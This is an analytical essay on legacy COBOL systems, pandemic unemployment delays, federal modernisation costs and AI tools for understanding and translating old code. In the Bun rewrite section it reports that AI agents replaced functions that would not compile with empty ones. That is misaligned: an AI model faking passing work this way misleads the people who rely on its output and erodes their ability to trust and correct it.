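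Evermore, who had interviewed the people who ran New Jersey's mainframe system, comes closest to showing that lost understanding of the code caused delays. She describes the system as fragile and poorly documented, a "black box" with code older than many of the agency's staff. So many developers had changed it over the years that any further change could have unintended effects. But she names no change that went wrong in 2020 because people didn't understand the code. The only specific thing she says the old technology prevented was a longer slot for weekly confirmations. That looks more like a shortage of capacity, because the state had introduced the slots to reduce the load.

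Wisconsin's unemployment system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had been extending for 50 years. That is more than two-thirds of the 12 million lines of COBOL that Union Pacific had to check for Y2K across its whole railway. Navarrete estimates that a modern language would need half as many lines, but 4.3 million would still be too many for anyone to remember.

Oklahoma blamed its mainframe. Ian King reported for Bloomberg that some claims there were taking as long as two weeks because of COBOL. That is no slower than the two or three weeks that New Jersey's commissioner gave as the normal wait for a claim without problems.

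The states also changed their rules faster than one would expect if nobody understood the programs. New Jersey, despite its black-box system, had Pandemic Unemployment Assistance running in a little over a month, which Evermore says was about average. The unemployment insurance staff set up the platform without the IT department, so they probably built it alongside the old system and left most of the COBOL alone. That is a sensible way to deal with code that nobody wants to change, although it gives the next maintainer one more system to understand.

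Old code probably had its largest effect on a decision Congress made before any state had started programming. Many policymakers wanted to replace a share of each worker's past wages, but Congress gave everyone the same $600. The following example compares the flat $600 with a federal top-up to 85 percent of former wages, for two hypothetical workers whose state pays half of their former wage.

| Former weekly wage | State benefit | Total with the flat $600 | Total with a top-up to 85% |
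|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250 | $850 (170% of the wage) | $425 |
| $1,400 | $700 | $1,300 (93% of the wage) | $1,190 |

To pay the flat supplement, the program adds the same amount to every payment. To pay the top-up, it has to look up the worker's wage, take 85 percent of it and subtract the state benefit, which leaves $175 for the first worker and $490 for the second. Most people who received the flat supplement got more from unemployment insurance than they had earned at work.

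Several people involved in the decision to pay a flat amount said the states' computers were the reason. The Dispatch's *'Supercharged' Unemployment Insurance and Working Through a Pandemic* quotes Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin as saying that most state systems used technology at least 30 years old, and that a flat amount was the only way to get the money out quickly and fairly. An adviser to Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, gave Navarrete a similar account. In the Senate, 47 Republicans voted to cap benefits at a worker's former earnings. According to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020), the states said they would need six to eight months to set up their systems for that. The committee had little reason to exaggerate the obstacle, because its party had wanted the cap.

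Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020) reported that the old mainframes could not calculate different payments for different workers. That can't be literally true, because they did it every week for ordinary benefits. RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) points out that a state has to know a worker's past wages to set the ordinary benefit, and says it would be simple to work out 85 percent of the wage. It still concludes that a percentage top-up was possible but neither practical nor politically palatable.

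So the machines could do the arithmetic, but changing the programs safely would have taken six to eight months. Lost understanding of the code probably accounted for some of that time. A programmer who knew the system well would have found the affected calculations sooner and had a better idea of what else to test. But nobody published a breakdown of the estimate, and other parts of the work would have taken time anyway. PUA had just extended benefits to the self-employed, who had no employer to report their wages. Each state also had its own benefit formula, and Congress needed a rule that every state could apply, so it was limited to what the slowest states could do, even though 22 states had already replaced their COBOL.

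Demand caused most of the delays, and old equipment, badly designed websites and too few staff caused much of the rest. Even if all the original programmers had still been at work in March 2020, the websites would have crashed, the phones would have jammed, and New Jersey would have had 100,000 claims a week to review by hand. The new programmes might have started days or perhaps a few weeks earlier, which would have mattered to people with no income but removed only a small part of the delays. The main evidence that lost understanding did serious damage is therefore the flat $600, and lost understanding was only one of several causes of that.

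The $600 supplement expired at the end of July 2020. The one that followed paid everyone a flat $300 a week and lasted until the summer of 2021. By then the states had had more than the six to eight months they had asked for, so either they had not used the time to prepare, or old computers had never been the only reason for a flat payment.

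## Why is it so costly to replace a system that nobody fully understands?

By 2020, 22 states had moved their unemployment systems off COBOL. A newer language and newer machines solve only part of the problem, because the replacement has to pay every worker the right amount, and some of the payment rules may exist only in the old code.

For example, a team working from the manual would leave out the cannery workers' divisor of 12, while a team copying the old code would keep it even if the legal settlement behind it no longer applied. To choose correctly, somebody has to notice the exception, find out why it exists and ask a lawyer whether the settlement still binds the state.

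A programmer who maintains the old system has to understand only the exceptions that a particular change affects, but a team that replaces the system has to understand all of them before the switch, or accept that it will get some wrong. An organisation that replaces its system therefore pays most of the cost of recovering this knowledge at once.

Working out what old code does can take a lot of work. The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions and disability benefits, had over 60 million lines of COBOL in June 2010, according to *The Social Security Administration's Software Modernization* (2012), a report by the agency's Office of the Inspector General. Union Pacific's Y2K estimate allowed one hour for every 60 lines. At that rate, the agency's code would take a million hours, or a year's work for 500 people. Union Pacific was looking only for dates, so understanding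 everything the code does would probably take longer.

### Recovering the rules by hand

A programmer usually starts from an important result, such as the weekly benefit in the payment file. She finds the instruction that calculates it and traces back every value and condition it depends on. For a cannery worker, she would find the division, then the test for employer 4410, then the file that supplies the employer number. She writes each branch as a sentence that a claims manager can check.

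She can also count how often each branch runs on real records. If nobody from employer 4410 has claimed in ten years, the exception may be obsolete. But some rules are meant to run rarely, such as the one that adds weeks of benefits only when a state's unemployment rate is high.

Then she interviews the people who use the system. They may know what an exception is for, and they may have habits that make up for faults in the program. If an agent always retypes a certain date before submitting a claim, the new system has to handle that date correctly, but she can't learn about the habit from the code.

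Organisations usually check the new system with a parallel run. The old and new systems process the same claims, a program compares the payments, and only the old system's payments go out. Suppose 300 of 100,000 claims come out differently. Someone has to decide in each case whether the new program is wrong, the old one was wrong, or the organisation wanted the change. At half an hour each, that takes 150 hours, although a single mistake often explains many differences. An SSA official told Federal News Network that the agency would split its mainframe applications into smaller pieces and compare results this way, to avoid replacing a whole application at once.

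A parallel run can't catch a missing rule if no claim in the trial uses it. If a rule affects one claim in 50,000 and claims are independent of each other, the chance that 100,000 claims include no example is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx 0.135$$

A team that had overlooked 200 rules as rare as this would still be missing about 27 of them after the trial. The cannery exception is even easier to miss, because a cannery lays off its workers together, so a short trial may fall between layoffs. A parallel run, like any other test, also can't show whether a correctly copied rule still applies.

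### The owner's options

Most of the alternatives to a full rewrite let the owner put off some of this work.

| Option | What changes | What the team has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | Nothing, until the rules change | The parts that each new rule affects |
| Wrap it | A new website or app exchanges data with the old programs | The format and meaning of the data going in and out |
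| Move it to new hardware | The machine, and perhaps the operating system | How the programs use files, other programs and features of the old machine |
| Translate it line by line | The programming language | Enough to test the result, but little about the reasons for the rules |
| Rewrite it | The code and usually the design | Nearly every rule, and whether it still applies |
| Buy a package | The organisation adopts a supplier's software | Every rule the package lacks, and which of them the organisation can drop |

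The Social Security Administration (SSA) has wrapped many of its programs. In 2011, 86 of its 439 COBOL applications also contained Java, a newer language that SSA uses to give old programs modern screens. Wrapping a program still requires some understanding of it, as New Jersey found when the questions on its website didn't match the information the old system required.

Moving to new hardware is fairly routine on mainframes. An IRS system from 1973 still used COBOL but ran on hardware that was six months old when auditors reviewed it for GAO's July 2025 report, *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*.

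Translation is attractive because software can do much of it, and nobody has to decide which rules still apply. But the translated program still divides by 12 for employer 4410, and the next programmer still doesn't know why. SSA told its auditors that it avoids straight conversion because the new code would keep the old code's inefficiencies.

Buying a ready-made software package saves programming only if the organisation can accept the supplier's rules. The Commerce Department bought a finance package in 1994 and modified it to suit its own work. GAO now lists that system among the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation. The department began a replacement programme around 2009, paused it from 2013 to 2018, and started using the new system at the first of three bureaus in October 2023.

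### What federal agencies pay and save

GAO chose the 11 systems by scoring 69 that agencies had named as their worst. The 11 were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. One IRS system, which processes business taxes, accounted for $332 million of that.

News reports sometimes suggest a far larger bill for old systems, but GAO's report doesn't support it. WLRN's *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of the $100 billion or more the federal government spends on IT each year goes to "outdated technology". In GAO's report, the 80 percent is for operating and maintaining all existing systems, and GAO considers the share for old ones uncertain.

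Only four of the 11 systems had estimates of both the cost of replacement and a yearly saving.

| System and starting year | Cost of replacement | Yearly saving | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract payments, 1964 | $60–90 million | $0.87–2.6 million | 23–103 |
| Homeland Security biometrics, 1994 | $630 million | $24 million | 26 |
| Controls for dams and power plants, 2001 | $6.7 million | $0.75 million | 9 |
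| Radiation monitoring, 1973 | $2.5 million | $0.17 million | 15 |

The last column leaves out interest, so payback would take longer than it shows. The Energy Department expected no saving from replacing its personnel system, and the IRS expected the replacement for its 1973 COBOL system to cost more to run than the original. Agencies therefore usually have to justify replacement on other grounds, such as better services or security. Seven of the 11 systems have known security weaknesses that only modernisation can remove.

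Missing skills are another reason, although GAO mostly describes a risk rather than an actual failure. The developers and technical experts on the Defense Department's contract-payment system are over 60 on average. Officials said they still had the skills they needed, but new COBOL and assembler programmers were hard to find and took a long time to learn the system. At the Environmental Protection Agency, the main developer of some of the radiation-monitoring software was already eligible to retire in 2021.

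Replacement plans have stalled mainly because of a lack of money and poor management. The Defense Department announced in March 2000 that it would retire the contract-payment system by October 2002. It missed that date because the available technology couldn't support the system's complex functions, a problem that may partly have arisen because those functions were hard to understand. It wrote a new plan in 2015 but never funded it. By 2025 it was testing tools to translate the code automatically. The Interior Department expected to replace its controls for dams and power plants by 2020, but it dismissed its contractor for non-performance in 2023 and now expects to finish in 2027.

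The IRS has changed its priorities more than once. GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* reports that the agency suspended two projects essential to replacing its 60-year-old master file of individual taxpayers. In March 2025, the IRS told GAO that it had paused its modernisation programmes while it reconsidered its priorities.

By February 2025, agencies had replaced three of the ten systems that GAO singled out in 2019. A bill introduced in the House in April 2026 would make agencies list all their old systems and write five-year plans for them, according to CGI, a contractor that sells such work.

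The IRS needs $72 million for a plan, prototypes and investigation before it can estimate the full cost of replacing its 1973 system. This is the closest available figure for the cost of finding out what a replacement would involve, and it is nearly five times the $15 million the agency spends on running the system each year. Some of the $72 million is probably the cost of working out what the old code does, but the IRS would need prototypes of new functions even if it understood every line.

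### Social Security's 60 million lines

The Social Security Administration (SSA) told its auditors that decades of added rules had made its systems increasingly complex, with limited documentation. When the agency redesigned the system that assigns Social Security numbers, it identified the lack of documentation as a significant risk, but it still built the new application, mostly in Java.

SSA disagreed that it faced a shortage of COBOL programmers. Its main systems office had 991 people with COBOL skills, and 55 had left in two years, or about 3 percent a year. It trained its own staff, paired newcomers with mentors, and transferred responsibility for applications before people retired. The auditors replied that newcomers might learn COBOL without learning the complex rules in SSA's programs. As Naur's two compiler groups suggest, SSA could have enough COBOL programmers and still have too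 few who understand those rules.

In 2005, the contractor Lockheed Martin estimated that redeveloping the Social Security Administration's (SSA) COBOL applications in another language would take 10 to 15 years. In October 2017, SSA started a five-year plan to replace its core systems. Ernst & Young audited the results for the SSA Office of the Inspector General's report *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024) and found that SSA had no approved strategy for replacing its old systems. In some cases, SSA had not kept cost records or checked whether projects were meeting their cost goals.

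These are management failures that would have caused trouble even if SSA's programmers had understood everything. The missing cost records also make it impossible to say how much SSA spent regaining lost understanding.

In March 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, was planning to rewrite the Social Security Administration's COBOL code within months, according to a *Wired* report cited by SiliconANGLE (2025). Experts warned that the tight schedule could disrupt payments to more than 65 million people, according to heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund*. A team working that fast would have had little time to recover the old code's rules by hand or to run the old and new systems side by side for even one full year.

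The rewrite had apparently not happened by early 2026. The Social Security Administration's *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report*, which gives the status up to 25 February 2026, describes a modernisation that will take several years. The agency had finished one of the three systems it named to GAO in 2019, but it expected another to take at least ten years from February 2025. It says it will build many of the changes auditors recommended into the new systems instead of the old ones. This avoids doing the work twice, but any delay to the new systems will also delay those improvements.

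### New Jersey's $200 million question

New Jersey's unemployment system has had no significant overhaul since the late 1970s, according to the state's labour department. The department proposed modernising it in 2003, but the state never approved the money. StateScoop reported that state technology officials had warned for years that they were short of people who could manage mainframes.

In early 2021, after the previous year's delays, the department put the cost of a new system at $200 million, while Governor Murphy's budget allocated $7.75 million for upgrades. Murphy, who had asked in April 2020 how the state had come to need COBOL programmers, argued that a complete overhaul would partly be "throwing good money after bad" unless the federal government overhauled the benefit system too. News 12's *Lawmakers ignored warnings that NJ’s outdated unemployment system could cause problems*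 (2021) reported both the department's estimate and Murphy's argument.

The state legislature's research office thought the upgrades proposed in 2003 would have left New Jersey much better prepared. The labour department replied that its systems had very few unplanned outages and that states with newer systems had done no better. Its commissioner said in NJBIZ's *Labor commissioner* that claimants' problems came from the rules on who qualifies rather than from technology. The department was defending its own record, but Navarrete's comparison gives its argument some support, since COBOL accounted for only a small part of the long delays.

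Other states' experience also gave New Jersey reason to hesitate. Pennsylvania started replacing its COBOL system in 2006, WHYY reported, and a $180 million project that NJBIZ dates from October 2019 was not ready for the pandemic. California had paid the consultancy Deloitte $161 million since 2010.

None of this shows that New Jersey kept its system because nobody understood it. The state declined to pay in 2003, and in 2021 it doubted that a new system would be worth the price. Lost understanding may have raised the $200 million estimate, but the department did not publish a breakdown. Evermore ranks New Jersey among the top states for access to benefits and the share of lost wages that benefits replace, though policy accounts for much of this.

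### Two replacements that went wrong

Michigan introduced a new unemployment system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), it cost $47 million, and a state report described it as designed to run without human intervention. A law professor who helped claimants told Michigan Public (2015) that it replaced the human adjudicators who had decided disputed claims.

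By mid-2015, MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 percent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The error rate may differ in the cases nobody reviewed. But the state's auditor general separately found that only 8 percent of the fraud findings survived an appeal, and that many people never received notice of the accusation (Michigan Public, 2016).

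Counts of the people wrongly accused range from at least 20,000 (Government Technology, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*) to more than 34,000 (Charette, 2018, *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*) and about 40,000 (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). The Ford School also reports that claimants waited nearly nine years to receive a $20 million settlement.

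Records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press* point to a fault in how the state loaded data into MiDAS, which often accused people without all the information it needed. Staff who knew the old data well might have spotted the fault before the launch, so lost understanding may have contributed to the false accusations. It is easier to show that the state had removed the people who could have stopped a false accusation afterwards. An adjudicator who noticed a gap in a worker's record, for example, could have telephoned the employer. Michigan later required staff to review fraud findings before sending them out, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database.

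Policy played a part too. Michigan had wanted the system to reduce fraud and raise revenue, and its penalty fund grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million. The share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits fell from 40 to 27 percent by 2019. Steve Gray, a former claimants' advocate who went on to run the unemployment agency, told Bridge Michigan that the low rate was "baked into the system". By December 2023, the agency was planning to replace MiDAS, which was then ten years old. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) called the system antiquated.

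The British bank TSB had trouble for other reasons. In April 2018, it moved about five million customers from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a platform built by a subsidiary of its new owner, Sabadell. The customers' data arrived intact, but the platform failed immediately, and many customers could not use their accounts. The failure cost TSB about £330 million that year. In 2022, British regulators fined the bank £48.65 million for poor control of the migration and of its supplier.

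Lloyds was still running the old system and knew how it worked, so lost understanding of the old code probably did not cause the failure. The new platform was not ready for live customers. A bank that no longer understood its old code would have faced the same danger, and would also have had to work out the rules built into that code.

### The case for keeping COBOL

Some organisations keep COBOL because it works well. The research firm Forrester, which SSA hired to assess its systems in 2011, found that large organisations with similar workloads had no plans to eliminate the language. SSA's auditors heard the same from large insurance companies. Forrester recommended that SSA keep COBOL for processing large volumes of transactions, use Java for internet applications, and replace only the programs that no longer met its needs.

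The figures that each side uses deserve caution. A survey commissioned by Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, found that the average American relies on COBOL at least 13 times a day. A 2008 white paper by the market analysts Datamonitor said COBOL handled 90 percent of financial transactions, and SSA's auditors repeat the figure without explaining how it was calculated. On the other side, Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) cites the consultancy McKinsey's finding that up to 70 percent of the software used by Fortune 500 companies is at least twenty years old. McKinsey advises companies on replacing such software, and age alone doesn't make a program costly or unreliable. The research firm IDC estimates that banks and other financial institutions will spend $57 billion on maintaining old payment systems in 2028, but this is a forecast.

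Supporters also say that COBOL is cheap per transaction, which is plausible for programs that process millions of records in a batch. SSA couldn't confirm this because it couldn't separate the cost of maintaining its old systems from its other maintenance costs. Its total maintenance costs rose from $89 million to $104 million between 2008 and 2010, after adjusting for inflation.

SSA listed COBOL's "self-documenting nature" among its protections against lost knowledge, but readable code seldom records why a rule exists. Keeping a system therefore makes sense only if the owner pays for people to learn it. The $60 million at the low end of the Defense Department's estimate would pay for 30 extra programmers for ten years, at $200,000 each a year. They could learn the contract-payment system from the present staff and write down the reasons for its rules, but they could not remove its security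 weaknesses. GAO's report indicates that only modernisation will do that.

The case for keeping the IRS's 1973 COBOL system is stronger. Its hardware and software are supported, it has no known security weaknesses of that kind, and replacing it would probably cost more than running it. Dave Hinchman, a GAO director, disagrees with the principle "if it works, don't fix it" because old tax systems make it harder to respond to new tax laws and see a taxpayer's account in real time. The IRS could meet part of that objection by wrapping the system, but programmers would still have to understand the code underneath to implement each new tax law.

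## Can AI tools recover the lost understanding?

Until recently, people had to work out an old system's rules by reading the code. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, can process code much faster than people can read it. If their explanations are accurate, recovering those rules should cost less, and losing experienced programmers should matter less. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) makes this argument for the company's coding tool, Claude Code. It claims that modernisation stalled because old code cost more to understand than to rewrite, and that teams can now finish "in quarters instead of years".

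### How the tools work on COBOL

Most tools start by mapping which programs exist, which other programs they call, and which files they use. Some connections are hard to spot because they run through shared data. For example, one program may write a file in the evening that another reads at night, although neither calls the other.

The tool then explains each part. A large system may not fit into a model's input, so Lei, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations*, explained the code in stages. One model explained each COBOL paragraph, a named block of instructions. A second model combined those explanations into a description of each file, and then of the whole project.

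A good explanation also has to cover the data declarations, which COBOL keeps in a separate part of the program. In the pension program that stored −65 as 65, the subtraction looks correct. Only the declaration of AGE, perhaps a thousand lines earlier, shows that the field can't hold a minus sign. *CoSTAR* (2026) trains models to identify and explain the fields that a section of code uses, so that the summary reflects their limits.

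The next step is to extract the business rules. *AgentModernize* (2026) describes a tool that lists each rule with a plain-English description, its location in the code, its inputs and effects, and a confidence rating. The tool also marks whether the code states the rule directly or the tool inferred it, for instance from a default value. A claims manager could check the list without knowing COBOL. The confidence rating comes from the same tool that extracted the rule, so it isn't an independent check.

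Finally, the tool translates the code and compares the new program's outputs with the old one's. When they differ, *SEDCoT* (2026) reduces the failing case to a small counterexample and gives it to the model to use in repairing the translation. Its tests rely partly on symbolic execution, which analyzes the code to find inputs that would reach each branch. For the cannery exception, this should produce a test claim from employer 4410, a case that a parallel run on real claims could easily miss.

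### One exception for one claim code

Explaining what code does, preserving its behaviour and knowing why a rule exists are different things. Suppose a state doesn't pay for the first week of a claim, but its program contains the line `IF CLAIM-CODE = 37 MOVE 0 TO WAITING-WEEKS`. The manual doesn't list code 37, and nobody at the agency remembers it.

A model can easily explain that, under this line, workers with code 37 get paid for the first week and everyone else has to wait. It can also translate the rule into a single line of Java that behaves the same way. The agency can confirm this by running claims with and without code 37 through both programs and checking that the payments match.

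But the agency still doesn't know why the exception exists. Perhaps a statute exempts people who lose their jobs in a natural disaster, and the state has to keep the line. Perhaps a 1993 memo waived the waiting week after one particular flood, and somebody should have deleted the line in 1994. Or code 37 may once have marked reopened claims, for people who had already served their waiting week, before the agency reused the number. The line is identical in all three cases, so reading it, however accurately, can't show which explanation is right. If 400 workers a year claim under code 37 and each gets $300 for the first week, the state is either paying what it owes or overpaying by $120,000 a year.

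A model can help find the reason if the agency gives it more than the code. It could quickly search the state's statutes for exemptions from the waiting week, along with any old memos that someone kept and scanned. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) takes this approach, combining evidence from several kinds of project records to summarise why programmers made a change. It also describes an earlier model that generated reasons from the changed code alone, but even that model learned from changes that programmers had explained in writing.

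If the only person who knew about the flood has retired, someone has to call her. A model may still offer a plausible reason, such as the disaster exemption, but that guess would be worse than no answer if the agency put it in its documentation and a later programmer relied on it.

### How accurate are the explanations?

Lei and colleagues tested their method on 14 open-source COBOL projects. Its project descriptions were at least as good as the developers' own in 9 of 11 cases. Its explanations of single paragraphs of code scored 6.01 out of 10, compared with 5.57 for a simpler method. Another language model gave the scores, so this is weaker evidence than a check by people who had worked on the projects. Two of the researchers work at IBM, which made one of the models they used.

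The test also needed correct comments from the original developers to compare with the explanations. Of the 2,316 paragraphs the researchers extracted, only 243 had a comment that both reviewers accepted. The results therefore apply to unusually well-documented code, but an agency would need the tool most for code without good comments. The models date from 2024, though, and newer ones would probably do better.

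Even with better models, the owner still has to spot wrong answers. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns that a model may write a fluent summary that completely misinterprets the business logic. The owner of undocumented COBOL has no correct summary to compare it with.

Researchers can seldom test their tools on real production code either. Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher (*Spec2COBOLRot*, 2026) try to get around this by having AI agents write COBOL programs and then degrade them until they are as tangled as real ones. They warn that the added complexity may not resemble a plausible history of maintenance. A strange exception in such a program has no real event behind it, such as a flood or a lawsuit, so researchers can't use it to test whether a tool finds the right reason.

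### Does the translated program behave the same?

No method can prove, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same results. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) therefore combines many partial checks, including ratings by language models. Proofs are possible in limited cases. *IRONPROOF* (2026) converts a COBOL program and its Python translation into logical formulas and checks whether they are equivalent, but its parser recognises only ten kinds of COBOL construct.

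The most informative independent test used a system still in business use, though not one written in COBOL. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) used Claude Code to move parts of a shopping mall management program to C# from Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. The program is over twenty years old and has more than 200 clients. Alves, who maintains it, chose 12 features with about 36,000 lines of code and listed their 331 rules and database operations by hand. The agent migrated each feature from a single prompt, and nobody corrected its work. Alves then looked for the listed rules in the new code and ran both versions to compare the data they stored.

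| Complexity | Features | Rules and database operations | Equivalent to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 75 | 92% |
| Medium | 4 | 126 | 81% |
| High | 2 | 130 | 47% |

The overall figure was 70 percent, which matches an average weighted by the number of rules and operations. If it was weighted that way, about 100 of the 331 rules and operations would be missing or different. About 70 of those would be in the two complex features, which calculate water and energy use and handle purchase approvals. An old benefit system probably has a lot of code like that.

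Migrations averaged about five minutes, and the complex ones cost about $10 each. At that price, a team could afford many more attempts, so the tool could probably do better than it did here if a person corrected it. But Alves could identify the missing rules only because he knew the old system well enough to list them.

Surana and Srinivasan (2026) point out in *f2x50* that most existing tests of translation tools use small programs or projects. They assembled 50 projects totalling 6.6 million lines in Fortran, a language even older than COBOL. Their collection has 561 tests of behaviour, or one for every 11,700 lines, so a translation could pass all of them and still contain many errors.

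*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) presents a method for COBOL in which AI agents help automatically generated tests reach branches they would otherwise miss. It also describes "broken-as-usual" cases, in which a program departs from its original definition but the fault has become part of the product. A test that compares the old and new programs' outputs will fail any new program that corrects such a fault.

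### What the sellers report

Anthropic's post gives no measured results from a COBOL project. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics* reports that IBM's shares fell nearly 13.2 percent on the day the post appeared, but the fall shows only that investors were worried. Anthropic leaves several decisions to the customer's COBOL engineers, including whether the tests are sufficient and which cases need an expert's review. Yet it also says that the developers who built these systems retired years ago and took their knowledge with them. An organisation that still has engineers who can make those decisions has lost much less of that knowledge than one that doesn't.

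Federal replacement projects stalled mainly because of a lack of money and poor management, so the claim that the cost of understanding code held up modernisation is also too simple. A tool that explains COBOL does little about a lack of money or poor management.

IBM replied the same day in *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), arguing that translating the code addresses almost none of the real difficulty, because mainframe programs depend on the machine's database, security and transaction software. IBM sells mainframes, so it benefits if customers stay on them. But it also sells AI tools for COBOL, and *IBM vs. Anthropic* (Ashley, 2026) notes that one of them, Project Bob, includes Claude among its models. The two companies therefore disagree much more about leaving the mainframe than about whether AI can explain the code.

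Thomas cites one customer that resembles a benefit agency, the National Organization for Social Insurance. The organization used IBM's tool to cut the time needed to find superfluous COBOL code by up to 94 percent, from about 8 hours to about 30 minutes. IBM chose the example, and Thomas doesn't explain how the customer measured the saving. Finding such code is also easier than finding every place that a new law affects.

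Even if the figure were typical, testing would limit the total saving. In the earlier invented example, cutting the successors' 60-hour search by 94 percent reduces their total from 112 hours to about 56, and the recovery time from 96 hours to about 40. Any further saving would have to come from faster checking.

### 535,496 lines in eleven days

The most impressive translation so far was from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, and did not involve COBOL. The translated program, Bun, runs JavaScript, the main language of websites, outside a browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig in a year. Zig requires programmers to release memory that a program no longer needs, and mistakes with this kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

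Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that he moved all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days that May. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. He ran about 50 automated workflows, which fit into five stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents also worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory.
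2. He tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the rest. One copy wrote the code, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and another applied the corrections.
4. None of the new code worked at first. The agents went through about 16,000 errors from the compiler.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and repaired what failed. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Sumner adopted the new code once every test had passed on all six platforms.

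Sumner had to step in several times. Early on, the agents interfered with each other's work. Later, when a function wouldn't compile, they replaced it with an empty one. He noticed both problems and changed the instructions.

The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. That is less than a third of the $1.10 a line that Gartner once estimated for Y2K repairs. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

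The new version broke at least 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, which the tests had not caught, an agent had left a placeholder value of 64 where the original used a much larger number. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of the account. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files in it. Prisma, which runs one of its products on Bun, repeated a test for a memory leak. The old version of Bun passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds.

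Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, raises the best objection. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks how tests that missed so many bugs in the old code can be relied on to check a million lines of new code that nobody has reviewed. Sumner says he read a lot of it next to the original, but he doesn't claim to have read it all. The 19 faults show that Kelley is right about gaps in the tests. But a translation has to match the old program, faults included, and that is easier to test for than the absence of bugs. Rust's compiler also adds memory checks that Zig's lacked, although about 4 percent of the new code is in blocks where Rust relaxes some of its rules. Kelley concedes that he hadn't thought the technology was ready, and that Sumner succeeded.

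### What an old benefit system lacks

Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* attributes the rewrite's success largely to an engineer who knew the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. A full run on one version of Linux made 1.39 million checks, or about 2.6 for every line of the original Zig code. The tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so they worked both before and after the move to Rust. Few old benefit systems are likely to have all of these advantages.

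| What Bun had | What an old benefit system is likely to have |
|---|---|
| Over a million automatic checks that work in any language | Records of past claims, with few examples of rare cases |
| The original author | Successors, sometimes only one |
| Versions for ordinary computers | Programs that depend on a mainframe's database and other software |
| Software developers as users, who notice crashes and report them | Claimants, who may not know that a payment is wrong |

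The first gap is the easiest to narrow, because the old system still runs and an agency can generate claims for rare cases and run them through both the old program and the new one. At Bun's 31 cents a line, translating Wisconsin's 8.6 million lines would cost less than $3 million. That estimate excludes new machines, data transfer and the tests, which the Bun team already had. But it suggests that translation may soon be a small part of the cost of replacing a system.

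The original author is harder to replace. Sumner could tell that an empty function was wrong because he knew what Bun was supposed to do. He also didn't have to recover any forgotten reasons, because he or his colleagues could probably explain any odd exception that the agents copied without explaining. In Naur's terms, Bun was alive before the move, whereas many old benefit systems are at least partly dead.

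### Who understands the system afterwards?

Sumner writes that anyone who understands the old Zig code will understand the Rust version, because the agents kept its structure. But if nobody understands a COBOL program, nobody would understand a Java version made the same way. Programmers call such code JOBOL. The agency could more easily hire people who know Java, but they still wouldn't know the system.

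Documents that models reconstruct from code can help recover lost understanding. In *The Code of Theseus* (2026), an AI agent rebuilt software libraries from such documents. Giving it the full set, rather than only a statement of what the software was for, brought the new version's structure closer to the original but did not significantly change how many tests it passed. This suggests that reconstructed documents can convey more of a design than Naur expected from documentation. However, the statements of purpose were also reconstructed from the code, and such reconstructions can't reveal a legal settlement that isn't recorded there.

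People may not need to remember how a system works if a model can explain any part of it on request. The agency could ask for an explanation whenever a law changed. This may well be enough for simple programs. For complicated ones, it works only if somebody notices when the explanation is wrong, and the agent in the Visual Basic test did worst on the complex features.

Edward Anderson, a business professor, interviewed dozens of programmers with two colleagues. In Texas McCombs' *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software*, he worries that fewer people will be able to notice AI tools' mistakes as experienced developers retire. Their successors, he warns, may use the tools on old systems without checking the results. He recommends making mentoring part of senior programmers' performance goals. His evidence comes from the interviews, and he doesn't measure how often developers fail to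 check the results.

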